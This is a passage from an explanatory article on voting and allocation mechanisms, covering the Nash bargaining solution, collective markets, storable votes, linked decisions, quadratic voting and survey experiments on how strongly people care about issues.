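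Rosa's prices depend on her own utilities, so she can gain by misreporting them. Suppose the garden is worth 0.8 to both, and the town always chooses the Nash bargaining solution. If Rosa claims that the garden is worth only 0.3 to her, the town builds it with probability 71% and the playground with probability 29%. Her true expected utility rises from 0.80 to 0.86, while Theo's falls to 0.57. If Theo also claims that the garden is worth only 0.3 to him, the town tosses a coin between their favourites, and each gets an expected utility of only 0.5.

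Ruling out all such lies can greatly reduce welfare. Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018), in *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, prove that any truthful rule has a worst-case welfare loss of at least order √*m*, even if it collects full utilities and uses lotteries. A rule using only rankings can match this bound. They also give an approximately truthful rule whose welfare is close to the best possible.

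### Treating an assignment as a shared decision

An assignment of flats can also be treated as a shared decision, with each complete assignment as one outcome. Gul and Pesendorfer show that every outcome of the pseudomarket for private goods is then also an outcome of the collective market. The office sets each person's price for a complete assignment equal to the pseudomarket price of the flat she would get in it.

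The collective market can have other outcomes too, because two people may pay different prices for the same good. In the 2020 version, Gul and Pesendorfer give an example of three people choosing among offices with a premium, a good or a standard desk. The first person values these at 10, 4 and 2, the second at 10, 7 and 3, and the third at 10, 5 and 1. The collective market has many outcomes, while the pseudomarket has only one, in which the second person gets the good desk and the other two toss a coin for the premium one.

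The two markets lead to the same utilities when people choose partners, such as roommates. Ten people can be paired in 945 ways, but each person has only nine possible roommates. Gul and Pesendorfer show that a person can buy chances of rooming with each of the nine and ignore how everyone else is paired. With equal budgets, the Nash bargaining solution is therefore also a possible outcome of a market for roommates.

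The collective market also works in some cases where the ordinary pseudomarket fails. Suppose one club needs two rooms at once, another can use either room, and each club has 1 point. Each club should get what it needs half the time. For the first club to afford only a half chance of both rooms, the two rooms' prices must add up to 2. The cheaper room then costs at most 1, so the second club buys it for certain, and the market can't clear. In the collective market, the organiser can charge each club 2 points for the outcomes it wants, and a coin toss is then an equilibrium.

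Each person needs a price for every possible outcome, and ten people can occupy ten offices in more than 3.6 million ways. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that this may make the market too unwieldy to use in practice.

### Saving votes for what matters

A group that makes several decisions can discourage exaggeration by limiting each person's total influence across them. In *Storable Votes*, Casella (2002) proposed letting members of a committee that meets regularly save votes for later decisions. The motivating example was the European Central Bank's Governing Council, which meets to decide on interest rates.

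*An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) examines a voting rule that gives each member one regular vote per proposal and some bonus votes to use when she likes. Suppose two members vote on two proposals and have two bonus votes each. How much a member cares about each proposal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and she learns it only when the proposal comes up. Without bonus votes, every disagreement would be a tie. Each member does best to spend both bonus votes on the first proposal if she cares more than 50 about it, and otherwise to save them for the second. If the members disagree on the first proposal, and one cares 80 about it and the other 30, the first member wins that vote by three to one. She would lose the second vote by the same margin if they disagreed again.

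The table shows theoretical predictions for two proposals. A score of 0 means that a coin toss settles every disagreement, and 100 means that the side with more at stake in total always wins.

| Members | Ordinary voting | With bonus votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 37 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 80.4 to 85.7 |
| 6 | 80.8 | 86.5 |

Bonus votes can do harm in a committee of three because members may reach the last proposal with different numbers of votes. Someone with three votes left can then defeat two opponents with one vote each, even if she cares less than they do.

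Casella and colleagues tested the rule with students at two Californian universities. The students rarely used the exact thresholds from the theory, but nearly all generally cast more votes when they cared more. This achieved, on average, 93% of the available gain over ordinary voting. With two voters, results were 38 points higher on the table's scale than under ordinary voting. They were 4 points higher with six voters and 3 points lower with three.

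In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (2008), Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues studied a simpler version using the 2006 student elections at Columbia University. Students ranked the contests by importance and said where they would use a single bonus vote. The researchers resampled these answers to simulate many elections. When the minority cared especially strongly, it had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, there was an 85–95% chance that total welfare rose.

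### Budgets of reports

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) limit what people can say instead of how many votes they can cast. Suppose two people repeatedly choose between two options. For each decision, a person prefers one of the options by 1 or by 2, and all four possibilities are equally likely. If they made only one decision, each would claim to prefer her option by 2. The best they could then do is vote and toss a coin when they disagree.

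Now suppose they make 100 such decisions together. Each person has to report each of the four possibilities exactly 25 times, and the group chooses the option with the higher reported total. Someone who claims a strong preference on a decision she hardly cares about has to claim a weak one on another. If she swaps a true 1 and a true 2, she becomes more likely to win the decision that matters less to her and less likely to win the one that matters more.

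If a person gets 1 or 2 when a decision goes her way and 0 otherwise, ordinary voting gives her an average of 1.125 per decision. Always choosing the option with the higher total value would give her 1.1875. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the results approach this ideal in every equilibrium as the number of decisions grows. Some people will have more than 25 strong preferences in one direction and must misreport a few of them, but the share of decisions affected shrinks towards zero.

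The method works for any collective decision with a limited number of options and types of preference, provided that the group's target is ex ante efficient. It needs no payments, but it requires many similar decisions, and the organiser has to know how often people hold each preference. Preferences must also be independent across people and across decisions. So a town that builds one park every ten years can't use it, and neither can a council in which the same members always care more.

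### Paying for votes

Quadratic voting, introduced by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, can work for a single yes-or-no decision. People buy votes with money, paying *cx*² for *x* votes, where *c* is fixed. If each extra vote has a probability *p* of changing the result, it is worth *pV* to someone with *V* at stake. The next vote costs her about 2*cx*, so she stops buying when *x* = *pV*/(2*c*). If *p* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, and the side with more at stake in total wins.

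Suppose a playground is worth €100 to one resident and would cost two others €40 each in lost peace and quiet. If they all buy one vote for every €20 at stake, the playground wins by five votes to four. It would lose an ordinary majority vote, although its total benefit exceeds its total cost by €20.

*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that only a quadratic price makes votes proportional to stakes in this way. It also shows that voters do not in fact all have the same chance of changing the result in equilibrium. Even so, quadratic voting becomes efficient as the electorate grows.

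The argument requires money because money has other uses, so someone with little at stake buys few votes and keeps the rest. But buying votes measures stakes by what people would pay, so a rich resident has more influence than a poor one who cares just as much.

A town can remove the influence of wealth by giving everyone the same number of credits to spend across several decisions. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes such a scheme for an election with several options. Credits have no other use, so payments don't enter people's utilities. Suppose each resident has 25 credits for two decisions, and a vote is equally likely to matter in both. A resident with stakes of 30 and 40 casts three votes on the first decision and four on the second, using 9 + 16 = 25 credits, and so does a resident with stakes of 3 and 4.

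Credits therefore show only how much a person cares about one decision compared with another. With only one yes-or-no decision, everyone spends all their credits on it, and the outcome is the same as under majority voting. Georgescu and colleagues argue that the results for money should carry over to large electorates, because each person then spends so little that even a small budget is enough. This shows that people would have enough credits for the votes they want, but those with little at stake still have no reason to leave credits unspent.

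Both versions are open to collusion. One person needs 36 credits to cast six votes, but two people can cast three each using a total of 18 credits. Georgescu and colleagues regard this as the scheme's most worrying weakness.

### A test on four Californian proposals

Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, compared storable and quadratic votes on real political questions. In May 2016 they asked 647 Californians about four proposals, on bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Respondents said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the proposals to show how important each was to them.

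About half of the respondents then received one bonus vote. The rest used a simplified form of quadratic voting and could cast four votes weighted 1 each, three weighted 1.2 each, two weighted 1.5 each or one weighted 2. All four results were the same as under majority voting, but the vote on immigration checks was very close. Casella and Sanchez therefore drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group to see how often the results would differ.

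| | Bonus vote | Quadratic votes |
|---|---|---|
| Elections in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the welfare missed by majority voting that the rule recovered | 29% | 64% |
| Elections with a minority win in which welfare fell | 28% | 36% |

The first row is an average over four assumptions about how people vote, and the other two use respondents' actual votes. The columns are not directly comparable, because majority voting already achieved 94% of the possible welfare gain over random decisions in the quadratic group, compared with 71% in the other group. When the researchers combined the groups and modelled how people would vote, quadratic votes achieved 97%, the bonus vote 94% and majority voting 89%. None of the differences in average welfare were statistically significant.

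Respondents also concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, although in theory only 24% should have. Because everyone had 100 points, the welfare figures are calculated as if everyone had the same amount at stake overall.

### Measuring who cares in a survey

Opinion surveys face a similar problem, since many people express opinions on issues that hardly matter to them. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, randomly assigned American respondents to one of three questionnaires. The first used Likert items, which ask people how far they agree with a statement. The second added a question about how important each issue was to the respondent personally. The third gave respondents a fixed budget for buying votes for or against each proposal at a quadratic price.

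Cavaillé and colleagues tested how well each version identified people who cared enough about an issue to act on their opinion. Both the importance question and the quadratic budget did better than Likert items alone, so even a simple extra question can capture some differences in intensity. But survey respondents have little to gain by calling every issue very important. When answers decide an outcome, voters can gain by doing this, unless emphasising one issue leaves them with less influence over the others.
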